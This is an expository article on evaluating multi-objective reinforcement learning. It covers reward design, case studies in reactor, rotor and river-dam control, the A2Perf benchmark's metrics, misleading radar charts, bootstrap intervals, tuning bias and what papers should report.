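| Scenario | What people know about the preferences | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | They can write them down before training | Train one policy | A wind farm whose owner has settled the trade-off between power and wear |
| Unknown utility function | They can write them down only later | Learn a set, then apply the formula | A wind farm where the cost of wear is still uncertain |
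| Decision support | They can judge results but not write a formula | Learn a set and let people choose | A reservoir shared by farmers, residents and a power company |
| Interactive decision support | They are unsure but can answer questions | Ask during training | A commuter weighing comfort against reliability |
| Dynamic utility function | The preferences change over time | Learn a set and switch between policies | Military purchasing under successive governments |
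| Review and adjust | They are unsure and may change their minds | Learn a set, choose, and review the choice before use | A traveller who may reconsider comfort and cost before leaving |

Weights suit the first two scenarios and inspection suits the third. In the last scenario, a review can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that keeps pollution low across a district but lets it rise around a school. The planners would then split pollution into two objectives, one for the whole district and one for sensitive places.

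The engineer with the four controllers is in the decision support scenario because the candidates are finished and the owner can look at them. The 20 ms deadline comes from the machine rather than from anyone's preferences, so it is a limit in every scenario.

### Who sets the numbers, and how much do they matter?

Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers should not set trade-offs in important decisions. An engineer who writes a single reward for controlling a reservoir is guessing both what the government wants and how the policy will respond. A single number also makes mistakes harder to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, a combined value function might show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. Separate estimates for each objective might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then decide whether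 the estimate was wrong or the weight on avoiding the dog was too high.

Some evidence suggests that a single reward can miss good policies. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used one reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several utility functions and found better policies.

Often no single person can supply the weights for each objective. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the stakeholders in a self-driving car. Their interests may deserve different weights in different regions, so one car might need several reward functions.

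Some limits need to be set more precisely than others. For the four controllers, any limit on inference time from 6 ms to just under 35 ms removes only C. Any minimum above 0 and up to 880 for the worst-10% average removes only B. The engineer can therefore misjudge both limits by a wide margin and still be left with A and D.

The fraction of worst episodes being averaged matters more. Over the worst 20%, B averages 500 and just meets the floor. Over the worst 10%, a controller that scores either 1000 or 0 meets a floor of 500 only if it fails in at most 5% of all episodes. B's true failure rate is probably at least 5.5%, so B probably misses the floor even if bad luck raised its failure rate in testing.

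The price of energy, in points per kWh, is the hardest number to set because training uses energy once while the controller earns its return in every episode. Suppose electricity costs €0.30 per kWh and a point of return is worth a tenth of a cent. A's extra 8 kWh cost €2.40, and its extra 20 points earn 2 cents per episode, so it takes 120 episodes to recover the cost. If the engineer had to train each kind of controller 200 times to find good settings, the extra energy would cost €480 and take 24,000 episodes to recover. The price therefore depends on how long the machine will run, which the owner is more likely to know than the engineer.

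Measurement errors also move the threshold. If the energy meter reads 25% too low, as software meters can, the true gap is about 10.7 kWh and the threshold is 1.9 points per kWh instead of 2.5. An owner who values a kWh at 2.2 points would then wrongly choose A over D.

### Trial and error in practice

Most practitioners choose less formally, by tuning rewards through trial and error, a practice Knox and colleagues found in driving research. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

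They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward failed at the real task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to drink forever. Most participants had ranked how good each state was and overlooked that rewards add up over time.

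Booth and colleagues also looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple learning algorithm performed with each. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8. A reward tuned for one algorithm can therefore make another look worse than it is. These results come from one small task, but it was simple enough that experts might have been expected to design a good reward.

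Language models now do much of this trial and error. They write a reward function as code, train a policy with it and revise the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on four collections of simulated robot tasks. Most of the rewards were still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights.

High scores did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's arm once pressed on it with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both also wrote the study, but the force was measured directly. Automating the search saves labour, but someone still has to notice when the reward omits something important,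 such as the force on the patient's arm.

### A reactor, a pair of rotors and a river

Studies that keep the objectives separate often stop before choosing a policy. In *MORL4PC*, Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025) control a simulated chemical reactor, aiming to minimize both the squared gap between a chemical's concentration and its target and the cost of heat plus a charge for emergency shutdowns. An evolutionary algorithm changes and recombines the weights of many policy networks and keeps a Pareto front of policies. Operators are meant to switch between these policies as conditions change.

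Kotecha and colleagues tested switching between policies during fouling, a build-up of deposits that reduces heat transfer efficiency. Switching kept the concentration much closer to its target than a single policy did, at similar cost. But they give no rule for which policy to switch to or when, so it is unclear whether an operator would do as well. The cost objective also includes a fixed price for an emergency shutdown, so someone had already made one of the most important trade-offs before training.

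Schäfer, Seliger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Industrial Control*, worked with a laboratory device whose two rotors tilt a beam to a target angle. The objectives were tracking error and electrical power, combined in the reward

$$R_t = -(1-\alpha)\,|\Delta_t| - \alpha\, P_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the normalised error and $P_t$ the normalised power. They trained five policies for each of seven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The policies with $\alpha$ of 0.25 or less overshot and kept oscillating, and policies with higher weights dominated them. Even with $\alpha = 0$, where tracking was the only goal, training did not produce the most accurate controller. The energy penalty evidently helped the algorithm learn smoother control, so a weight on energy can improve tracking too.

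Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the optimiser, which updates the network's weights, caused part of this effect, which was weaker with a simpler optimiser. They also ran one policy for each $\alpha$ on the real device and got similar results. They did not select a final policy or argue for a particular trade-off. They plan to automate the choice of $\alpha$ by modelling the Pareto front. This would find the available trade-offs with less training, but it would not determine which one a factory should use.

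Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, simulated four dams on the Nile over 20 years, with a decision every month about how much water to release from each. There are four objectives:

- a small shortage of irrigation water in Egypt
- a small shortage of irrigation water in Sudan
- enough water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam to generate power
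- high hydropower production in Ethiopia

Osika and colleagues compared three multi-objective learning algorithms with EMODPS, an evolutionary method from water management. EMODPS found 327 policies on average. GPI-LS found 41 and reached 68% of EMODPS's hypervolume, while PCN reached 10%. The paper's text gives 10–11% for the third algorithm, CAPQL, but the raw figures in its results table give about 1%. The training budgets may also have favoured EMODPS. It used 20,000 evaluations, and if each was a full 20-year simulation, that is 4.8 million monthly decisions, compared with 200,000 for each learning algorithm. The study compared sets of policies and did not recommend a particular policy.

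*Measuring the Performance of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning algorithms* (Kontak, 2024), a bachelor's thesis on the same river, comes closer to choosing a policy. It tested another learning algorithm, whose best policy produced 3.9 TWh of hydropower a year, while the best EMODPS policy produced 15.1 TWh. For comparison, it also shows two compromise policies from an earlier study by Sari. One is at or above the 45th percentile of the EMODPS policies on every objective. The other scores more than 0.82 on every objective, where 0 is the worst result in the set and 1 is the best.

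Neither threshold reflects anything a government has asked for, and both depend on which policies are in the set. If an algorithm found a hundred more policies with high hydropower, the 45th percentile for hydropower would rise, and the old compromise might fail the test even though its effects on the river had not changed. Both rules also treat the four objectives equally, and two of them are Egypt's. Kontak warns against using the policies as official guidelines and notes that the work assumes cooperation and goodwill between the three countries. Osika and colleagues describe the countries' negotiations as stalled.

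## How should several metrics be measured and reported together?

Every way of choosing between policies needs numbers for return, failures, timing and energy that come from comparable tests. Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues (2025), in *A2Perf*, present a benchmark that collects such numbers in one place. It has three kinds of task. The policy places blocks of circuitry on a computer chip, fills in forms on mock websites, or makes a simulated four-legged robot copy the recorded gait of a dog. The benchmark sorts its 17 metrics into four groups:

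| Group | During training | With the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data cost | energy behind any recorded training data | none |
| Application performance | mean return over 100 episodes; total return across related tasks | none |
| System resources | energy, power, memory, elapsed time | inference time, power, memory |
| Reliability | five metrics of variation and worst cases | spread and worst cases over 100 rollouts |

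The seven reliability metrics come from Chan and colleagues. Uchendu and colleagues train every algorithm from ten seeds and name the groups of metrics that matter most for each kind of task. For chip design, they stress consistent rollouts because designers refine the layouts by hand and want a predictable starting point.

### PPO and SAC on a walking robot

On the "dog pace" gait, mean return does not separate PPO from SAC:

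| Metric | Better | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | higher | 9.94 ± 15.59 | 6.96 ± 6.72 |
| Short-term risk in training | lower | 5.81 | 10.19 |
| Long-term risk in training | lower | 13.00 | 25.82 |
| Spread between training runs (IQR) | lower | 9.63 | 3.61 |
| Average of the worst training runs | higher | 13.74 | 8.55 |
| Spread between rollouts (IQR) | lower | 8.76 | 4.80 |
| Average of the worst rollouts | higher | 0.46 | 1.69 |
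| Training energy | lower | 32.5 kWh | 36.2 kWh |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, not confidence intervals, so overlapping ranges do not prove that the algorithms are equally good. If the figures describe the spread across the ten seeds, a 95% confidence interval for PPO's advantage runs from roughly −9 to 15 points, so ten seeds are too few to tell which algorithm has the higher mean.

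Uchendu and colleagues therefore turn to the reliability metrics. During training, PPO's long-term risk (the drawdown metric) is half of SAC's, and its short-term risk is 43% lower. They suggest that PPO may be safer for training on a real robot. After training, SAC's worst rollouts return 3.7 times as much as PPO's, and PPO's rollouts vary 1.8 times as much as SAC's, so they consider SAC's gaits more consistent in use.

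The other rows complicate both conclusions. PPO's training runs differ from one another 2.7 times as much as SAC's, which matters to anyone who can train only once, although PPO's worst runs still end higher than SAC's. SAC's 3.7-fold advantage in worst rollouts is a ratio between two bad results, since its worst rollouts return only a quarter of its mean. On the other two gaits, trot and spin, SAC's worst rollouts were again better than PPO's. But on trot SAC's rollouts varied more than PPO's (1.25 to 0.89), and on spin PPO had no advantage in short-term risk.

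PPO's worst training runs average 13.74 and its mean return is 9.94, but these figures are not directly comparable. The first comes from performance at the end of training and the second from 100 separate test episodes. If both were measured the same way, the worst runs could not average more than all the runs together.

### What imitation costs once its data are counted

Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning that trains a network to copy recorded actions. It needs very little energy itself, but somebody had to produce the recordings. Uchendu and colleagues record them from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and put the cost of a dataset made by $k$ policies at

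$$C = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_k}{k}$$

where $E_i$ is the energy that went into training policy $i$. Adding this cost changes the comparison a great deal:

| Task | Cloning alone | Cloning with its data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout (Ariane processor) | 0.11 kWh | 48.39 kWh | DDQN 108.20, PPO 120.53 kWh |
| Dog pace | 0.11 kWh | 22.64 kWh | PPO 32.46, SAC 36.22 kWh |
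| Dog trot | 0.12 kWh | 15.89 kWh | PPO 16.82, SAC 19.17 kWh |
| Dog spin | 0.10 kWh | 30.27 kWh | PPO 17.42, SAC 18.88 kWh |

DDQN is double DQN. On the chip task, behavioral cloning still costs less than both alternatives, and its return falls between theirs. On the dog spin task, it costs more than either alternative and scores less than half as much.

The formula averages the policies' training energy, though, where a total would be more natural. If three separately trained policies produced the chip data, their training used about 145 kWh in total, more than either DDQN or PPO needed. The average can also fall when more energy goes into the data. If two policies took 40 and 56 kWh to train, the dataset's figure is 48 kWh, and adding recordings from a third policy that took 12 kWh lowers it to 36. The benchmark also sums the figures for separate datasets, so splitting the first two policies'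 recordings into two files raises the figure from 48 to 96 kWh.

Adding up the training energy of each policy could count some energy twice, because Uchendu and colleagues saved policies at intervals during training, and two of them may come from the same run. The cleanest figure is the total energy of the training runs that produced the data. If several projects use the dataset, each can count its share of that total.

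### Which metrics to include

Nkhumise's doctoral thesis on robot arms, *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses different metrics. It evaluates algorithms on exploration and robustness, and recommends watching the trained robot as well. One exploration metric, effort, divides the length of the path that training takes through the space of policies by the length of the shortest path to the best policy. If training travels 50 and the shortest path is 10, the effort is 5. Another metric measures sensitivity to settings as the gap between an algorithm's performance when tuned for each task and its performance with one group of settings for all tasks. That gap matters to an engineer who often has to set up new machines.

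A new metric needs its own test, because its values can have tight confidence intervals and still measure the wrong thing. Nkhumise checked PIC, a published measure of how easy a task is, computed from the returns of untrained, random policies. For tasks with frequent rewards, PIC rated a two-joint arm as easier than one-joint arms, but the two-joint arm was the hardest for trained agents. The differences in PIC were statistically significant by a wide margin.

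### Tables, Pareto plots and ranks

The dog pace table in *A2Perf* has 19 rows for three algorithms, which is hard to take in. The four invented controllers show what information shorter formats lose. The last two columns give each controller's average rank over the four metrics, with ties sharing a rank.

| Controller | Mean return | Worst 10% | Inference time | Training energy | Mean rank | Mean rank without D |
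|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 900 | 6 ms | 10 kWh | 2.63 | 2.13 |
| B | 900 | 0 | 5 ms | 8 kWh | 2.63 | 1.88 |
| C | 950 | 950 | 35 ms | 60 kWh | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| D | 880 | 880 | 1 ms | 2 kWh | 2.25 | – |

Chan et al. and Nkhumise use mean ranks to compare results across tasks with different reward scales. But ranks ignore the size of a difference, so C comes second overall even though it cannot meet the 20 ms deadline. A candidate's rank also depends on which others are included. If the engineer drops D, B moves from joint last to first with no change in its results.

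A Pareto plot shows the sizes of differences, but only for two metrics at a time, or three with difficulty. B dominates A on mean return and energy, while D dominates B on the worst 10% and energy. Which controller looks redundant therefore depends on the choice of axes, and 17 metrics give 136 possible pairs.

Dominance becomes rare as metrics are added, so using all of them does not help. If two algorithms are equally likely to win on each of four independent metrics, one dominates the other one time in eight. With 17 such metrics, this happens about once in 65,000 comparisons.

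A weighted score at least makes its weights explicit, whereas mean ranks weight the metrics implicitly, through the choice of competitors and the overlap between metrics. For example, listing mean memory and peak memory separately counts memory twice.

### Why a radar chart can mislead

A radar chart plots an algorithm's value for each metric on a separate spoke around a common centre and joins the points into a polygon. Uchendu and colleagues draw one for training and one for the finished policy on each task. People tend to read a bigger polygon as a better algorithm. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses the polygon's area as an overall score.

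The area of a radar chart with $n$ spokes is

$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{n}\right)\left(r_1 r_2 + r_2 r_3 + \dots + r_n r_1\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the value on spoke $i$. Each term multiplies two neighbours, so a high value counts for little next to a low one. The angle between spokes has no meaning, as *On Defining Chart Types Boundaries* (2026) points out, and the designer can usually put the metrics in any order.

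The table gives the radar-chart area for each of the four controllers under two axis orders and two scales. Mean return is opposite inference time in the first order and opposite the worst-10% return in the second. On the relative scale, the worst of the four controllers on each metric gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the fixed scale, 0 and 1 correspond to 0 and 1000 for both returns, 20 and 0 ms for inference time, and 60 and 0 kWh for energy. Inference times above 20 ms also get 0.

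| Controller | Relative scale, first order | Relative scale, second order | Fixed scale, first order | Fixed scale, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

C has two high values and two zeros, so its polygon is a triangle when the high values are side by side and a line with no area when they are opposite each other. On the relative scale, B's area also halves when the order changes.

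The winner is A on the relative scale and D on the fixed one. The relative scale stretches the 70-point gap between the best and worst mean returns over a whole spoke, so D scores 0 for a return of 880. *PLUTO* (2025), which compares chart designs for a tool that assesses public value, notes that separate axis scales can distort comparisons of proportions, and that a common scale from 0 to 1 can hide how large the differences are. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) lists stretched axes and the use of area to represent quantities among the ways charts mislead.

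The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of metrics. *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety*, a medical statistics paper, gives it as $\frac{1}{2}(J-1)!$ for $J$ metrics. Four metrics have 3 orders, while the 12 spokes of the training charts for chip layout in *A2Perf* have about 20 million. A designer can use this freedom without intending to deceive. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, an article on human behaviour, acknowledges placing two measures on opposite sides of a chart to get a symmetrical shape.

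An origami plot partly solves this problem. According to *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), it gives each metric its own spike, whose shape doesn't depend on its position, though the overall outline still changes with the order of the metrics. The total area amounts to an equally weighted score, which would be simpler to print as a number. A row of small bar charts, one per metric with its own units and interval, avoids the problem altogether.

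### Intervals for every metric

*A2Perf* prints standard deviations for some metrics and a single number for the worst cases, so readers cannot tell how much of SAC's 3.7-fold advantage is chance. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, recommend the bootstrap as the default way to get a confidence interval:

1. Take the $n$ results and draw $n$ of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
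2. Compute the metric on the drawn results.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values is the interval.

The method works for a worst-case average as well as for a mean, and it shows how much less certain the worst-case average is. For controller B, the mean return of 900 has an interval of about 840 to 950, while the average of 500 over its worst 20% of episodes has an interval of about 200 to 750. When the data are several rollouts from each of several training runs, the researcher should draw whole runs rather than individual rollouts.

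The bootstrap cannot account for failures that are missing from the sample. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of runs end very badly. A sample of ten runs includes none of these failures 60% of the time, and the bootstrap interval is then misleadingly narrow and too high. They needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean.

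Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval for showing what a single training run may produce. It contains a chosen share of all runs, such as 90%, with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With those values, an interval from the lowest to the highest result requires 46 runs.

Comparing two algorithms takes fewer runs when both are tested on the same random events. The researcher gives the environment its own seed, so that run 7 of each algorithm gets the same starting states, and then computes an interval from the differences between paired runs. Hard starting states affect both algorithms, so their effect on the difference largely cancels out.

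### Tuning can decide the winner

Even a perfect interval does not make a comparison fair if one algorithm was tuned more than the other. Suppose 20 settings of an algorithm are equally good, returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 100, and the researcher tries each setting with three seeds. The best-scoring setting will, on average, appear about 108 points better than it is. For a rival with only five settings, the overestimate is about 67 points. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for each algorithm, then running the chosen setting again with new seeds and reporting only those results.

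They also tried to reproduce a well-known HalfCheetah comparison from the paper that introduced SAC, in which SAC beat DDPG. They used 30 runs per algorithm, while the original used five. When they followed the published description, SAC's average was lower than the published one and its results varied more. Examples in the released code began with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention, and adding these brought the average close to the published one. They reproduced the narrow published range only by keeping the best 5 of the 30 runs, which they did as an experiment and call bad practice. This does not prove that the original researchers selected their runs.

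A software bug may have lowered DDPG's returns in the original comparison. With settings that others had tuned for DDPG, and without random first actions for either algorithm, DDPG did as well as SAC and probably better. All of these results were episodic returns. The original conclusion depended on the seeds, an unreported detail and a weak baseline.

### What a paper should state

Uchendu and colleagues plan a public leaderboard whose entries must include the processor models, the software framework, the Python version, the operating system, the number of seeds and all the settings. Their list does not ask how many settings people tried or which metric they cared about most. A fuller list would include these items:

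- The hardware and software behind each number. The abstract of *A2Perf* describes web agents that respond at human speed on consumer hardware, but its appendix lists an Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor, for all measurements of finished policies.
- An exact definition of each metric and the episodes it covers. *A2Perf* defines generalisation as the sum of mean returns over all tasks, including the one the policy trained on. For PPO on dog pace the sum is 3.36 and the trained task alone contributes 9.94, so either the other gaits had negative returns or the table holds something other than a sum.
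- The number of seeds, and any runs the researchers dropped or repeated, with the reason.
- The length of training and any limit on episode length. Patterson and colleagues found that a limit of 200 steps made an algorithm on MountainCar look better and much steadier than a limit of 10,000.
- The tuning budget for each algorithm, meaning the number of settings, the seeds per setting and the energy used.
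- The baselines and who tuned them, along with a very simple one such as random actions.
- A confidence interval for every metric, and a measure of spread where individual runs or rollouts matter.
- The number of comparisons, and the correction for it.
- The primary metric, fixed before the experiment, and any limits that the other metrics had to meet.

For the machine with the 20 ms deadline, the last item could be mean return as the primary metric, with the requirements that 99.9% of actions arrive in time and that the worst 10% of episodes average a return of at least 500. Readers who prefer a different metric can still use the full table.

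### Do more metrics make it easier to mislead?

The more metrics a researcher measures, the more likely it is that one will favour her algorithm by chance. Suppose she compares two identical algorithms on 17 independent metrics and tests each at the usual 5% level. The chance of at least one false difference is 58%, and the chance of one that favours her own algorithm is 35%. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers these figures but doesn't remove the problem. Patterson and colleagues warn against running an experiment without a hypothesis and then searching for a performance measure on which one's own algorithm looks best.

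The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 17 metrics, each difference has to pass at 0.3%, and keeping the intervals as narrow as before takes about 2.3 times as many runs. Naming a primary metric in advance avoids most of the extra runs. The researcher tests that metric at the full 5% and either reports the others descriptively or corrects only for the few she makes claims about. Inference time and memory rarely need a correction, because researchers can measure them thousands of times and the differences are often far larger than the noise.

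Restricting everyone to one metric would not remove the temptation to report selectively, because researchers who report only return can still choose between final and average return, how long to train and which seeds to use, as the HalfCheetah case shows. A complete table also makes selective emphasis visible. In *A2Perf*, the discussion of dog pace mentions only the two risks on which PPO does better, but the table also shows that PPO's training runs vary more than SAC's.

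The other part of the objection concerns compute. Extra metrics often add little, because they use existing runs. The reliability metrics need only the learning curves and some rollouts, and a software meter can record energy in the background. Extra seeds add much more. Ten PPO runs and ten SAC runs on dog pace used about 690 kWh, and 30 of each would use about 2,060 kWh.

Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers who cannot do enough runs should do different research, just as a laboratory with money for only one rat should not publish a study of one rat. In reinforcement learning, that could mean using a smaller task or comparing fewer algorithms. This is harder when the question is about one particular machine, but the paper can then at least report the wide intervals and leave the ranking undecided.

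### How many benchmarks report this way?

In 2025, Uchendu and colleagues compared their benchmark, *A2Perf*, with 11 others, including the Atari suite, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. By their count, six of the 11 measured generalisation, one measured reliability (Safety Gym, a set of tasks with safety costs), and none measured system resources or data cost. They were arguing for their own benchmark, and their table records only whether each kind of metric is present. Researchers can add missing measurements to a benchmark, as Tanaka and Mahmood did with 100 runs per task on the Control Suite.

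Newer benchmarks have adopted parts of this reporting. *CRAX* separates safety cost from reward, uses ten seeds and compares training times. RLScale-Bench separates running cost from limit violations, but it and *PowerZooJax* use five seeds, which Patterson and colleagues consider too few for strong claims in almost all cases. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes one of its seven parts to building and evaluating systems, including evaluation methods and common failures.
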